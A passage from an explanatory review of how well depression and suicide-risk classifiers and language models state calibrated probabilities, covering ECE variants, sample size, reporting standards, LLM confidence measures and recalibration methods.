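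A tiny change in the predictions can also change ECE greatly, and more patients would not fix this. Suppose that 50 of 100 people are depressed and a classifier gives everyone 50%. Its ECE is 0. If the classifier instead gives 50.1% to the people who are depressed and 49.9% to the others, the result depends on the bins. With a bin boundary at 50%, ECE rises to about 0.5, because the predictions in both bins are still close to 50% while the actual rates of depression are 100% and 0%. If both values fall in the same bin, ECE stays at 0.

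Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a moving average. At each point t on the probability scale, they average the errors (outcome minus prediction) of all n people, giving most weight to those whose predictions are close to t. They then add up the absolute size of this average along the whole scale:

smooth ECE = ∫ |(1/n) Σ K(t, f_i) × (y_i − f_i)| dt

Here f_i is person i's predicted probability, y_i is that person's outcome, and K is a bell-shaped weight with width σ. A wider bell smooths away more of the error, so the measured error falls as σ rises. Błasiok and Nakkiran set σ to the one value that equals the resulting error, so the analyst doesn't have to choose it. In one of their illustrations, ECE with 15 bins is 0.161 and smooth ECE is 0.138.

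*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language-model calibration, instead fixes σ at 0.05 to make its results easier to compare with ordinary ECE calculated in bins five percentage points wide. Two papers can therefore report slightly different quantities under the name "smooth ECE".

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists the measure's stability and speed as advantages and its more complicated definition as a drawback. The review also classes it as not proper, because predicting the prevalence for everyone still earns a perfect score. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) raises a related objection, that the accompanying diagram leaves out sharpness, which is roughly how informative the predictions are. This omission made two recalibration methods hard to compare. Smoothing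 also does not remove sampling error, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier's errors rarely average exactly zero in a finite group.

### Chance-level ECE

If a classifier is 75% confident about each of seven people, it can be right about five of them (71%) or six (86%), but not 75%. ECE averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. Chance-level ECE is the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier would show from sampling error alone.

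A rough formula takes three steps. In a bin of m people who each have probability p, the observed rate varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). If that variation follows a normal distribution, the average distance from p is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. With n people in B equal bins, m is n/B and every bin has the same expected gap, so

chance-level ECE ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)) × √(B/n)

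The next table uses p = 0.75, which suits a classifier whose typical confidence is 75%.

| People tested | 1 bin | 5 bins | 10 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (DAIC-WOZ development set) | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 47 (DAIC-WOZ test set) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 189 (all of DAIC-WOZ) | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The first row applies to the very low ECE reported for SpeechT-RAG, which came from 35 interviews. The chance level is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many. With ten bins, reducing it to 0.02 takes about 3,000 people.

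The normal approximation is coarse when bins are tiny. Thirty-five people in ten bins means three or four in each, and the observed rate in a bin of four can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. At p = 0.75, an exact calculation gives an average gap of 0.21 for three people and 0.16 for four, while the formula gives 0.20 and 0.17. The chance level is also lower if the classifier is more confident, since p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, or if most people fall into a few large bins. Consistency resampling accounts for all of this because it uses a study's actual predictions and bins. For the 100 people in the first example, the chance-level ECE is about 0.046, and the measured ECE is 0.085.

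With 35 people, ECE barely distinguishes a well-calibrated classifier from a poorly calibrated one. If they were split into five bins of seven, all with confidence around 75%, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average ECE of 0.13. A classifier that was ten points overconfident about everybody, and so right 65% of the time, would average 0.16. In both cases, ECE would typically vary by about 0.04 from one sample of patients to the next. An ECE far below the average for a perfectly calibrated classifier doesn't prove exceptional calibration. It may come from luck, from bins so broad that errors cancel, or from choosing the model or the bins after seeing the results.

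Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulation. They repeatedly drew 200 predictions and outcomes from a perfectly calibrated model and calculated ECE with 15 equal-width bins. The ECE was consistently well above the true value of zero. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models and smaller with equal-count bins. They squared the gaps, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from the formula above.

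This bias can lead researchers to choose the wrong recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues found that, for three of ten image classifiers, ECE selected the same method as a more careful estimate of the true error. Their alternative, which adds equal-count bins as long as the observed rates keep rising from bin to bin, matched the careful estimate's choice for seven. Another option is to estimate the bias in each bin and subtract it, which worked better when the model was well calibrated.

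Adding bins increases noise but hides less of the real error. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived upper limits on the combined bias for both kinds of bin and used them to find the number of bins that keeps it smallest. *V-ECE* (2026) reduces the problem to determining whether each prediction is too high or too low. An analyst who knew this could average the errors with the appropriate sign, and chance errors would cancel. However, the directions have to come from separate labelled data, which researchers with 35 labelled interviews have little of, and any wrong directions make the estimate too low.

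### Why random seeds do not give a confidence interval

Researchers often train the same model several times from different random starting points, called seeds, and report the average result with its standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much the result varies between training runs, but not how much it would vary with different test patients, because every run is tested on the same ones.

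Suppose five training runs with different seeds give ECEs between 0.05 and 0.06 on the same 35 patients. Another 35 patients could easily give 0.15, and we couldn't tell this from the five results. If training involved no randomness, the ECE would not vary across seeds, but the uncertainty about patients would be just as large. Hua and Zhou make this point about their own study. They trained with three seeds for each of five simulated hospitals, but they count the 15 runs as only five independent units because the three runs for each hospital share its test images.

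A confidence interval has to account for chance in which patients were sampled. Analysts usually compute one with the bootstrap, by drawing patients at random from the test set, with replacement, recalculating the measure, and repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. Bootstrap intervals for ECE are still biased upward, because each redrawn sample adds chance gaps to those already in the data. Intervals for the intercept and slope are easier to interpret, because those measures show the direction of an error.

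### How many patients a validation study needs

A validation study tests a finished model on people whose data were not used to build it. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show how unreliable the results can be when the study is too small. They took a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, assumed that its probabilities were exactly right, and simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each, with about 43 deteriorating in each study. The calibration curves should all have followed the diagonal, where observed risk equals predicted risk. Instead, the observed risk on the curves ranged from about 0% to 30% for patients with a predicted risk below 5%, and from about 60% to 100% at a predicted risk of 90%.

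Older guidance bases sample size on the number of events, meaning people who have the outcome. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more, based on tests of six published models on samples drawn from a large dataset. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites earlier advice to have at least 100 events and 100 non-events, and preferably more than 250 of each. DAIC-WOZ has only 57 positive interviews, 12 of them in its development set.

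Riley and colleagues consider such rules a starting point only, since precision also depends on how the predicted risks are distributed. They instead work out how many people a study needs for a confidence interval of a chosen width. For the covid-19 model, their targets required:

| To estimate | People | Events |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 347 | 149 |
| Ratio of observed to expected cases | 423 | 182 |
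| Calibration slope | 949 | 408 |

Estimating the calibration slope requires by far the most people, 949, so the study would need that many. At that size, calibration curves from simulated studies mostly differed by 5 to 15 percentage points at a given predicted risk. With 100 events, they differed by 20 to 25 points. Increasing the sample to 2,137 people narrowed the spread only slightly, to between 5 and 10 points, and Riley and colleagues think the increase would be hard to justify. These figures are specific to one model and one set of targets, so a depression screen would need its own calculation. If the dataset already exists, researchers can instead calculate the expected precision from the number of people in it.

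The DAIC-WOZ development set, with 35 people, is too small to estimate even the simplest measure of calibration precisely. If a classifier's probabilities add up to exactly 12 expected cases, matching the 12 observed, the ratio of observed to expected cases is 1.0, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.63 to 1.58. The classifier could therefore be overstating the overall risk by more than half or understating it by more than a third. The interval for the calibration slope would be even wider relative to any useful target.

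### What researchers should report

The main reporting standard for medical prediction models, including those based on machine learning, is a checklist of 27 items. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, developed it through two rounds of surveys and a meeting of researchers, clinicians, journal editors and patients. Several of its items bear directly on calibration. Researchers should

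- explain how they arrived at the size of the study and why it was sufficient
- give the number of participants and of outcome events in each analysis
- name every measure and plot they used to evaluate the model, with reasons
- report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups
- say whether they recalibrated the model, and how.

A separate item covers methods for handling uneven classes, such as the extra weight Kang and colleagues gave to depressed participants. Anyone who uses such a method should explain why and describe any later recalibration.

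The checklist does not require ECE. According to its glossary, calibration is best assessed with a smoothed curve based on individual data. Van Calster and colleagues also include a smoothed calibration plot in their core set, along with the AUC, a decision curve and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the condition, but they leave out ECE. For the reasons above, a study that does report ECE should probably also state the number and type of bins, whether the figure refers to confidence or class probability, and the chance level for that sample.

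TRIPOD+AI covers how a study is reported. It doesn't assess the study's quality or set a minimum sample size, so a study of 35 people can comply by stating that it is too small to be conclusive. The guideline is stricter about evaluation data, which should include nobody whose data was used to train the model, tune its settings or choose between versions. The DAIC-WOZ development set exists for tuning, so results on its 35 interviews meet this definition only if the researchers did all of that with other data.

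## Are a language model's own confidence statements calibrated?

A language model's confidence statements are usually not calibrated well enough for a clinic to take them at face value. On medical exam questions, the stated confidence of the best recent models differs from their accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average, while one small model was off by 49. Few studies have measured the calibration of language models on mental-health text, and those that did found average errors of 6 to 38 points.

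### Three ways to get a number

Suppose we give a model an interview with a man who has slept badly for a month and stopped seeing his friends. We ask it whether he is depressed and tell it to answer "Yes" or "No".

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If asked whether a person has depression, it might give "Yes" a token probability of 0.60, "No" 0.15 and all other tokens a combined 0.25. To get the class probability of depression, we divide the probability of "Yes" by the total for the two permitted answers, which gives 0.60/0.75, or 80%.

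A user can also ask the model for a percentage, and it might write "Yes, 90%". This stated confidence is ordinary output text, so it need not match the token probability. The user is asking for a class probability with "How likely is it that he is depressed?" but for confidence in the answer with "How sure are you of your answer?"

Sampling agreement estimates confidence by asking the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and counting the answers. If 14 of 20 answers are "Yes", the estimate is 70%. This takes 20 times as much computing, and the result still typically varies by about 10 points from one set of 20 to the next. If the model answers at once with a single word, the count normally just approximates the token probability. The count is more informative when the model reasons first, because different lines of reasoning can end in different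 answers. Once the model has written "so he is probably depressed", the token probability of "Yes" may be close to 100% even if the case was evenly balanced.

Anyone who runs an open model can read its token probabilities, but many commercial interfaces hide them, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*. Users can get stated confidence from any model that follows instructions and measure sampling agreement through any interface that allows repeated, varied answers. These measures are not interchangeable. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

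### How later training distorts token probabilities

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text by minimizing log loss. Log loss is strictly proper, so its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. If 30% of passages that begin a certain way continue with "yes", the best probability for that token is 30%. Pretraining therefore encourages calibration, but to frequencies in text rather than among patients.

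Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several studies in which this post-training made calibration significantly worse. One cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model scores the responses and often gives higher scores to confident ones, whether or not they are correct.

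Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also make it overconfident. Suppose 70% of people who give a certain kind of interview are depressed. A model that answers "Yes" with probability 70% will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but one that always answers "Yes" will be right 70% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the token probability of "Yes" towards 100%, although the true risk is 70%.

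Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, compared three kinds of further training on the same maths problems, starting each time from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct final answers. On-policy distillation had the model write its own solutions and trained it to match the stronger model's token probabilities throughout them. Li and colleagues measured confidence by how concentrated the token probabilities were, and tested whether confidence was higher when the model succeeded. This is a test of discrimination, although the paper calls it calibration.

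Before the model wrote any reasoning, its confidence predicted whether it would solve a problem. The AUC of this prediction was 0.59 for the starting model, 0.64 after distillation, 0.53 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.32 after reinforcement learning. An AUC of 0.32 means that confidence tended to be higher for problems the model went on to fail. Once the solutions were complete, however, confidence was most useful in the model trained with reinforcement learning. Taking a majority vote among only the most confident 10% of solutions raised that model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered accuracy for the distilled and fine-tuned models. In the distilled model, wrong solutions ended up with higher confidence than right ones.

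The point in a response at which a researcher reads the token probabilities can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. The experiment covers only maths and one fairly small model. That model had already been through post-training, so the experiment does not measure how the first round of post-training affected it.

Further training can improve calibration if it is designed to do so. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. The method improved calibration on two sets of questions unlike those used in training.

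### Older models on medical exam questions

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no reasoning, and the researchers recorded the token probability of the letter. The study excluded Claude and Gemini because they did not provide token probabilities. The nine models are now old, and the strongest was GPT-4o.

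For most of the models, stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUCs were 0.51 to 0.70, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability. Typical stated values ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1 70B to 100 for GPT-3.5. The models usually gave multiples of five, and their stated confidence was high even when their answers were wrong.

Token probabilities also had better Brier scores than stated confidence in every model. The difference was small for GPT-4o, which scored 0.09 with token probabilities and 0.10 with stated confidence. Small models did much worse, with scores as high as 0.35 for Gemma 2 9B's token probabilities and 0.42 for Phi-3-Mini's stated confidence. Giving every answer a confidence of 50% would have scored 0.25. GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, so giving each of its answers a confidence of 89% would have scored 0.098,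 about the same as its stated confidence.

A better Brier score doesn't always mean better calibration, and some of the larger models had a lower calibration error with stated confidence than with token probabilities. Token probabilities were also generally too high, but they could still be used to identify doubtful answers. For GPT-4o, the best cutoff was a token probability that rounds to 100%. Of the answers above it, 98% were correct, compared with 66% of those below it. The researchers chose this cutoff using the same questions they tested it on, so it may do slightly worse on new ones.

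Token probability kept its advantage on exam questions from India, France, Taiwan and mainland China, although two small models had AUCs below 0.60 on the mainland Chinese questions. Changing the prompt made little difference.

### Newer models

Two studies measured language models' stated confidence on questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical exam questions. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) used 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) used 500.

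| Model | ECE, Boie and colleagues | ECE, Tahermazandarani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.060 | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.063 | 0.040 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.091 | – |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.092 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.094 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| Llama 3 8B | – | 0.171 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 0.193 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 0.489 |

GPT-5 may be better calibrated than these figures suggest. Boie and colleagues calculated ECE within each specialty and then averaged the results. With 100 questions, accuracy of about 90% and five equally full bins, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance. The corresponding chance level for GPT-5 in the other study is roughly 0.03 to 0.04. Sampling error could therefore account for most of GPT-5's measured error, but it cannot explain the overconfidence of Mistral 7B, which stated an average confidence of 99% and got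 half the questions right.

Calibration also varied by subject. Boie and colleagues found an average ECE across the six models of 0.041 for skin conditions and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. They did not control for question difficulty, and differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones.

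Newer models do not always state well-calibrated confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions on subjects such as spatial reasoning and arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the worst at 0.367. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

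Stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities. This was true of every model in *Safety-Flag* (2026), a study of models that screen online content for harmful material. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared the two measures on general-knowledge questions and found them about equally well calibrated in English. In African languages, stated confidence was worse, with an ECE of 0.561 compared with 0.429 for token probability. There is less evidence on sampling agreement. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* cites a study of open-ended clinical cases in which sampling agreement separated right from wrong answers only moderately well, with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.79.

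### Exam answers and patients' risks

Someone with perfect knowledge could be certain of the correct answer to an exam question, but an interview does not settle whether a person is depressed. Suppose 100 people give interviews that are alike in every relevant respect, and 30 of them score 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Even a perfect reader could not tell which 30, so the best possible class probability for each person is 30%.

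A model's confidence in an exam answer only has to reflect the limits of its own knowledge and reasoning, but in screening it also has to reflect information missing from the interview. A model may be justified in being nearly certain that a man described poor sleep and low mood without being justified in being nearly certain that he is depressed.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the correct answer from each exam question and added the option "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 69%, and its expected calibration error rose from 0.040 to 0.600. In a separate test with the original options, warning the models that clinical details might be missing barely changed their confidence. These results are a reason not to assume that good calibration on exams will carry over to screening interviews, although removing an answer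 is not the same as giving a model an uninformative interview.

*Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested three older models on real patients' wrist X-rays. Each model looked for fractures and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Gemini 1.5 Pro stated a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. For all three models, scores based on stated confidence separated fractured from unfractured wrists no better than chance.

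Text about a patient can leave a lot uncertain. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* used US veterans' clinical notes, and the best language-model features gave an AUC of only about 0.64 among veterans already classed as low risk. In *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on what 70 people saw and typed on their phones. The AUC was 0.83 for later moments from the same people, but about 0.50 for people the model had not seen before. Better models might extract more from the same material. But when discrimination is this weak, a calibrated classifier must give most people a probability close to the prevalence, so frequent stated probabilities of 90% or 95% would be a warning sign.

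### Depression, stress and suicide risk

Papers on mental-health screening with language models rarely report calibration. Most give accuracy, F1 or similar scores, and some researchers discard probabilities they already have. In *Navigating through the hidden embedding space*, Ravenda, Raballo and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to fill in a 21-item depression questionnaire from people's Reddit posts. For each item, they read the token probabilities of the scores 0 to 3, kept the most probable score, and reported how closely the results matched people's own answers. They also describe a "cautious bias" in small models, which tend to overstate symptoms, but a hit rate does not measure how much that bias distorts the probabilities.

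Three studies report calibration error. Vu and Balloccu (2026), in *Prompts Without Evidence*, prompted small models to distinguish 701 people with major depression from 1,071 controls, using clinical and demographic records converted to text. Kapizov and Kumar (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Language Models for Mental Health Text Classification*, fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on two sets of Reddit posts. Dreaddit is labeled for stress, and SWMH has five classes that correspond to the forums the posts came from, such as those for depression and anxiety. *Towards Cross-Task Suicide Risk Detection via Speech LLM* (2025) reports calibration error for a model fine-tuned on speech.

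The last column below gives the Brier score of a constant prediction based on how common each class is. For five classes, the score sums the squared errors for all five, so it can exceed 1.

| Model and task | ECE | Brier score | Constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, prompted, depression | 0.376 | 0.370 | 0.24 |
| Ministral-3-3B, prompted, depression | 0.361 | 0.354 | 0.24 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned, stress | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.25 |
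| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned, five forums | 0.183 | 0.467 | 0.77 |
| Speech model, fine-tuned on one task, suicide risk | 0.099 | – | – |
| Speech model, fine-tuned on several tasks, suicide risk | 0.061 | – | – |

The two prompted models did worse than a constant prediction. Both rarely labelled anyone depressed. A classifier that called everyone a control with near-certainty would be correct for about 60% of these people and have an ECE of about 0.40, close to the measured values. When Vu and Balloccu added a passage to the prompt that mentioned brain scans, without supplying any, ECE fell to 0.164 and 0.199. The average probability of depression rose among patients and controls alike. The passage contained no new information about anyone, so much of the improvement probably came from a bias towards depression offsetting the models' original bias towards controls.

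Fine-tuning gave SmolLM2 useful but still poorly calibrated probabilities. Its expected calibration error on 715 stress posts was 0.176, far above the roughly 0.04 that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance with ten bins. Kapizov and Kumar found overconfidence in several bins and warn against treating the outputs as clinical risks.

Their scoring method may also distort the probabilities. Because some labels contain more tokens than others, they averaged the log-probability per token before converting the scores to probabilities. Suppose the model gives a one-token label a probability of 0.6 and a three-token label 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. Normalizing these two values directly would give the first label 74%, but averaging per token first gives each label 50%.

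The speech model's confidence was hardly informative, despite a low ECE of 0.061. The study also reports normalised cross-entropy, which compares the model's log loss with that of a constant confidence. Higher is better, and zero means no improvement over the constant. The version trained on one task scored −0.235, and the version trained on several scored 0.013.

Some studies compare severity ratings instead of probabilities. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a study in which chatbots underrated the most acute cases among veterans and overrated the least acute, compared with clinicians. Probabilities with that pattern would span too narrow a range.

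Fine-tuning can produce the opposite fault. In *HiPAD* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on depression questionnaire scores was better than the smaller RoBERTa at identifying who was depressed. But its predicted scores agreed less well with the real ones, and ranged from 0.67 to 9.78, compared with 2.0 to 5.0 for RoBERTa. *HiPAD* concludes that such a model needs recalibration before use.

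## How far does recalibration after training correct the probabilities?

Recalibration can often correct probabilities that are too high, too low, too extreme or not extreme enough, given enough labelled cases from the population where the tool will be used. It adjusts the classifier's output with a simple function and doesn't change the classifier itself, so it cannot fix a classifier that ranks patients badly. Recalibration appeared to fail in a study of smartphone screenshots and suicidal thoughts, but the reported figures suggest that the probabilities needed little correction.

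### Four recalibration functions

To recalibrate a classifier, an analyst takes labelled cases that were not used in training, finds the function that best fits the classifier's probabilities to the outcomes, and applies that function to each later patient's probability. Two common functions adjust the log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert the result back into a probability with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

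| Method | New probability | Fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z/T) | 1 |
| Platt scaling | σ(a × z + b) | 2 |
| Piecewise-linear mapping | Straight lines joining a few points | 2K for K segments, or K + 1 if the analyst fixes the breakpoints |
| Isotonic regression | A staircase g(p) that never goes down and minimises Σ(y − g(p))² | A height for each step and the boundaries between steps; the data determine how many |

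Temperature scaling divides all log-odds by the same number, T. A prediction of 95% has odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of ln 19 = 2.94. With T = 2, the log-odds become 1.47, and the new probability is 1/(1 + e^(−1.47)), or about 81%. The same temperature raises 5% to 19% and leaves 50% unchanged. Temperature scaling can therefore correct probabilities that are too extreme or too close to 50%, but not a classifier that overstates everyone's risk.

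Platt scaling can correct both kinds of error because it adds an intercept. It fits the same regression that is used to estimate the calibration intercept and slope, so the line that Mao and colleagues fitted for their student model is a Platt correction.

Some researchers put the probability p into Platt's formula instead of the log-odds. No choice of the parameters a and b then returns every p unchanged, so this version distorts a classifier that is already calibrated, as *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) points out. In simulations in *Classifier Calibration* (2021), this version corrected an underconfident classifier well but did little to correct an overconfident one.

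Isotonic regression merges neighbouring predictions when the higher one has the lower observed rate of depression, the same method Dimitriadis and colleagues use to choose bins. Suppose six people have predictions of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the second, fifth and sixth are depressed. The person at 20% is depressed and the next two are not, so all three get a probability of 33%. The person at 10% gets 0%, and the top two get 100%. A later patient with a prediction of 60% would then also get 100%, based on only two people. Analysts commonly replace probabilities of 0% and 100% with slightly less extreme values.

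Piecewise-linear mapping is also flexible, but it has no jumps. Between two breakpoints b₁ and b₂, where the line has heights h₁ and h₂,

g(p) = h₁ + (h₂ − h₁) × (p − b₁)/(b₂ − b₁)

A piecewise-linear map with five segments requires fitting ten numbers, six heights and four inner breakpoints. *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) used five segments to recalibrate confidence in individual words. Every word in a recording supplies a labelled case, whereas a depression interview supplies only one. In their study of depression and Alzheimer's disease, Wu and colleagues fitted a piecewise-linear map on a small validation set of interviews. This reduced the depression ECE of a standard neural network from 0.312 to 0.217.

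### Ranking and tied scores

Applying a strictly increasing function to patients' scores preserves their order, including ties, so it does not change the AUC, which depends only on the ranking. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and Platt scaling is strictly increasing when its slope, a, is positive. Isotonic regression can change the AUC because each flat step gives the same probability to people whose scores used to differ.

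Recalibration functions that use only the classifier's score cannot give different probabilities to two patients with the same score. Suppose a classifier gives 30% to 200 people, half with a true risk of 10% and half with a true risk of 50%. About 60 of the 200 are depressed, so the classifier is already calibrated at 30%. Telling the two groups apart would take more information, such as the answer to another question, or a better model.

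*Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that a recalibration method that never gives two different scores the same probability cannot guarantee calibration for every possible population, even with unlimited data. This limit applies to strictly increasing functions such as temperature and Platt scaling, which work when the classifier's errors have roughly the shape their formulas assume.

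### The price in labelled cases

*From Uncertainty to Precision* recommends separate sets of labelled cases for training, recalibration and testing. Classifiers usually do better on their training cases than on new ones, so a recalibration function fitted to the training cases would make the wrong correction. Testing on the cases used for recalibration would overstate how well the correction works. If the dataset is small, cross-validation allows the same cases to be used for both training and recalibration. The analyst trains three models, each on two-thirds of the data, and fits the function to the predictions each model makes for the third it was not trained on.

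Even a single fitted number is imprecise in a small sample. Suppose an analyst uses the 35 interviews in the DAIC-WOZ development set, 12 of them positive, to fit only an intercept, which corrects the overall level of risk. The intercept's standard error is at least 1/√(35 × 0.34 × 0.66), or about 0.36. For someone whose true risk is 30%, the corrected probability could easily be anywhere from 18% to 46%. With 1,000 interviews and a similar share of positives, the range would be about 27% to 33%.

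Flexible recalibration functions need more cases because they can fit chance patterns. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, recalibrated boosted decision trees on eight classification problems, using between 32 and 8,192 cases. Platt scaling worked better than isotonic regression, the more flexible method, when there were fewer than about 2,000 cases. Platt scaling helped even with very small sets, but boosted trees suit it well because their errors have the S shape that its formula corrects.

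The most direct evidence from mental health comes from a questionnaire-based score. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) used a 2015 survey of US school students to build a model that identifies those who reported a suicide attempt in the past year, then applied it unchanged to four later surveys. The AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86 and the calibration slope stayed close to 1, but the model overstated average risk in three of the four later surveys.

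Ma and colleagues then used the same sample of newly labelled students to compare three repairs: correcting the intercept alone, correcting the intercept and slope (Platt scaling), and refitting the whole model. They repeated the comparison 50 times for each survey and sample size. The table shows how often each repair, using 1,000 students, brought the intercept within 0.10 of zero and the slope between 0.90 and 1.10.

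| Survey | Intercept before repair | Intercept only | Intercept and slope | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | −0.27 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | −0.12 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 0.03 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | −0.15 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

Correcting only the intercept was the most reliable method, partly because the slope needed no correction. A classifier with a badly wrong slope would need that corrected too. In 2021 the original model already met the standard, and correcting its intercept made it fail 16% of the time. With 2,000 students, the intercept correction succeeded in 92% to 100% of repetitions. Refitting the whole model with only 250 students, of whom about 19 to 27 had attempted suicide, lowered the AUC by about 0.04.

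The labelled cases must come from the population where the tool will be used, because the correction can differ from one population to another. A clinic cannot work out the correction from prevalence alone. The old model overstated risk in 2019 and 2023, even though suicide attempts were more common in those years than in 2015. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case in heart disease. A model developed on patients of whom 31% had blocked arteries overstated risk at an Austrian hospital where 44% of patients had them.

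### Smartphone screenshots and suicidal thoughts

Jacobucci and colleagues recruited 79 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and analysed data from 70 of them. For 28 days, an app took a screenshot every five seconds while the phone was in use. Six times a day, participants were asked to rate two statements about wanting to die or taking their own life, on a scale from 1 to 5. Any rating above 1 counted as suicidal ideation.

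The best model was a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL, which reads images as well as text. Jacobucci and colleagues trained it on the first 70% of each person's assessments, using screenshots from the two hours before each one, and tested it on the remaining 30%. The model gave each screenshot a probability, and the average of these probabilities was the prediction for that assessment. The test set had 1,123 assessments from 64 people, and 34% were positive.

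Before recalibration, the calibration slope was 4.89, the intercept −2.24 and the Brier score 0.147. Since the ideal slope is 1, Jacobucci and colleagues concluded that the probabilities were not nearly extreme enough. They fitted Platt scaling on 523 of the test assessments and evaluated it on the other 600. It changed almost nothing, giving a slope of 4.74 and a Brier score of 0.146. They suggest that averaging over screenshots had narrowed the range of the probabilities, and that correcting this takes more than a simple order-preserving function.

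*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) explains mathematically why averaged forecasts tend to be underconfident. The usual remedy is to apply an order-preserving function. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) lists several studies that used such functions to move averaged forecasts towards 0 or 1, in one case with logistic regression.

Platt scaling on log-odds also makes the slope exactly 1 in the cases used to fit it. In new cases, the slope after scaling equals their original slope divided by the original slope in the fitting cases. A slope of 4.74 after scaling would therefore mean that the original slope was almost five times as large in the 600 assessments as in the 523.

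The two parts could differ because the same people were assessed repeatedly. Of the 64 people, 25 had the same outcome at every test assessment. When Jacobucci and colleagues replaced each prediction with that person's average, the AUC was 0.86, up from 0.83. Much of the model's success therefore came from separating people who tended to have suicidal thoughts from those who did not, although it also had some ability to predict when they had them. Jacobucci and colleagues do not state how they split the 1,123 assessments. If each part contained different people, a correction learned from about 30 of them might fit the others poorly, whereas if the same people were in both, the correction should have worked better than it would for new people.

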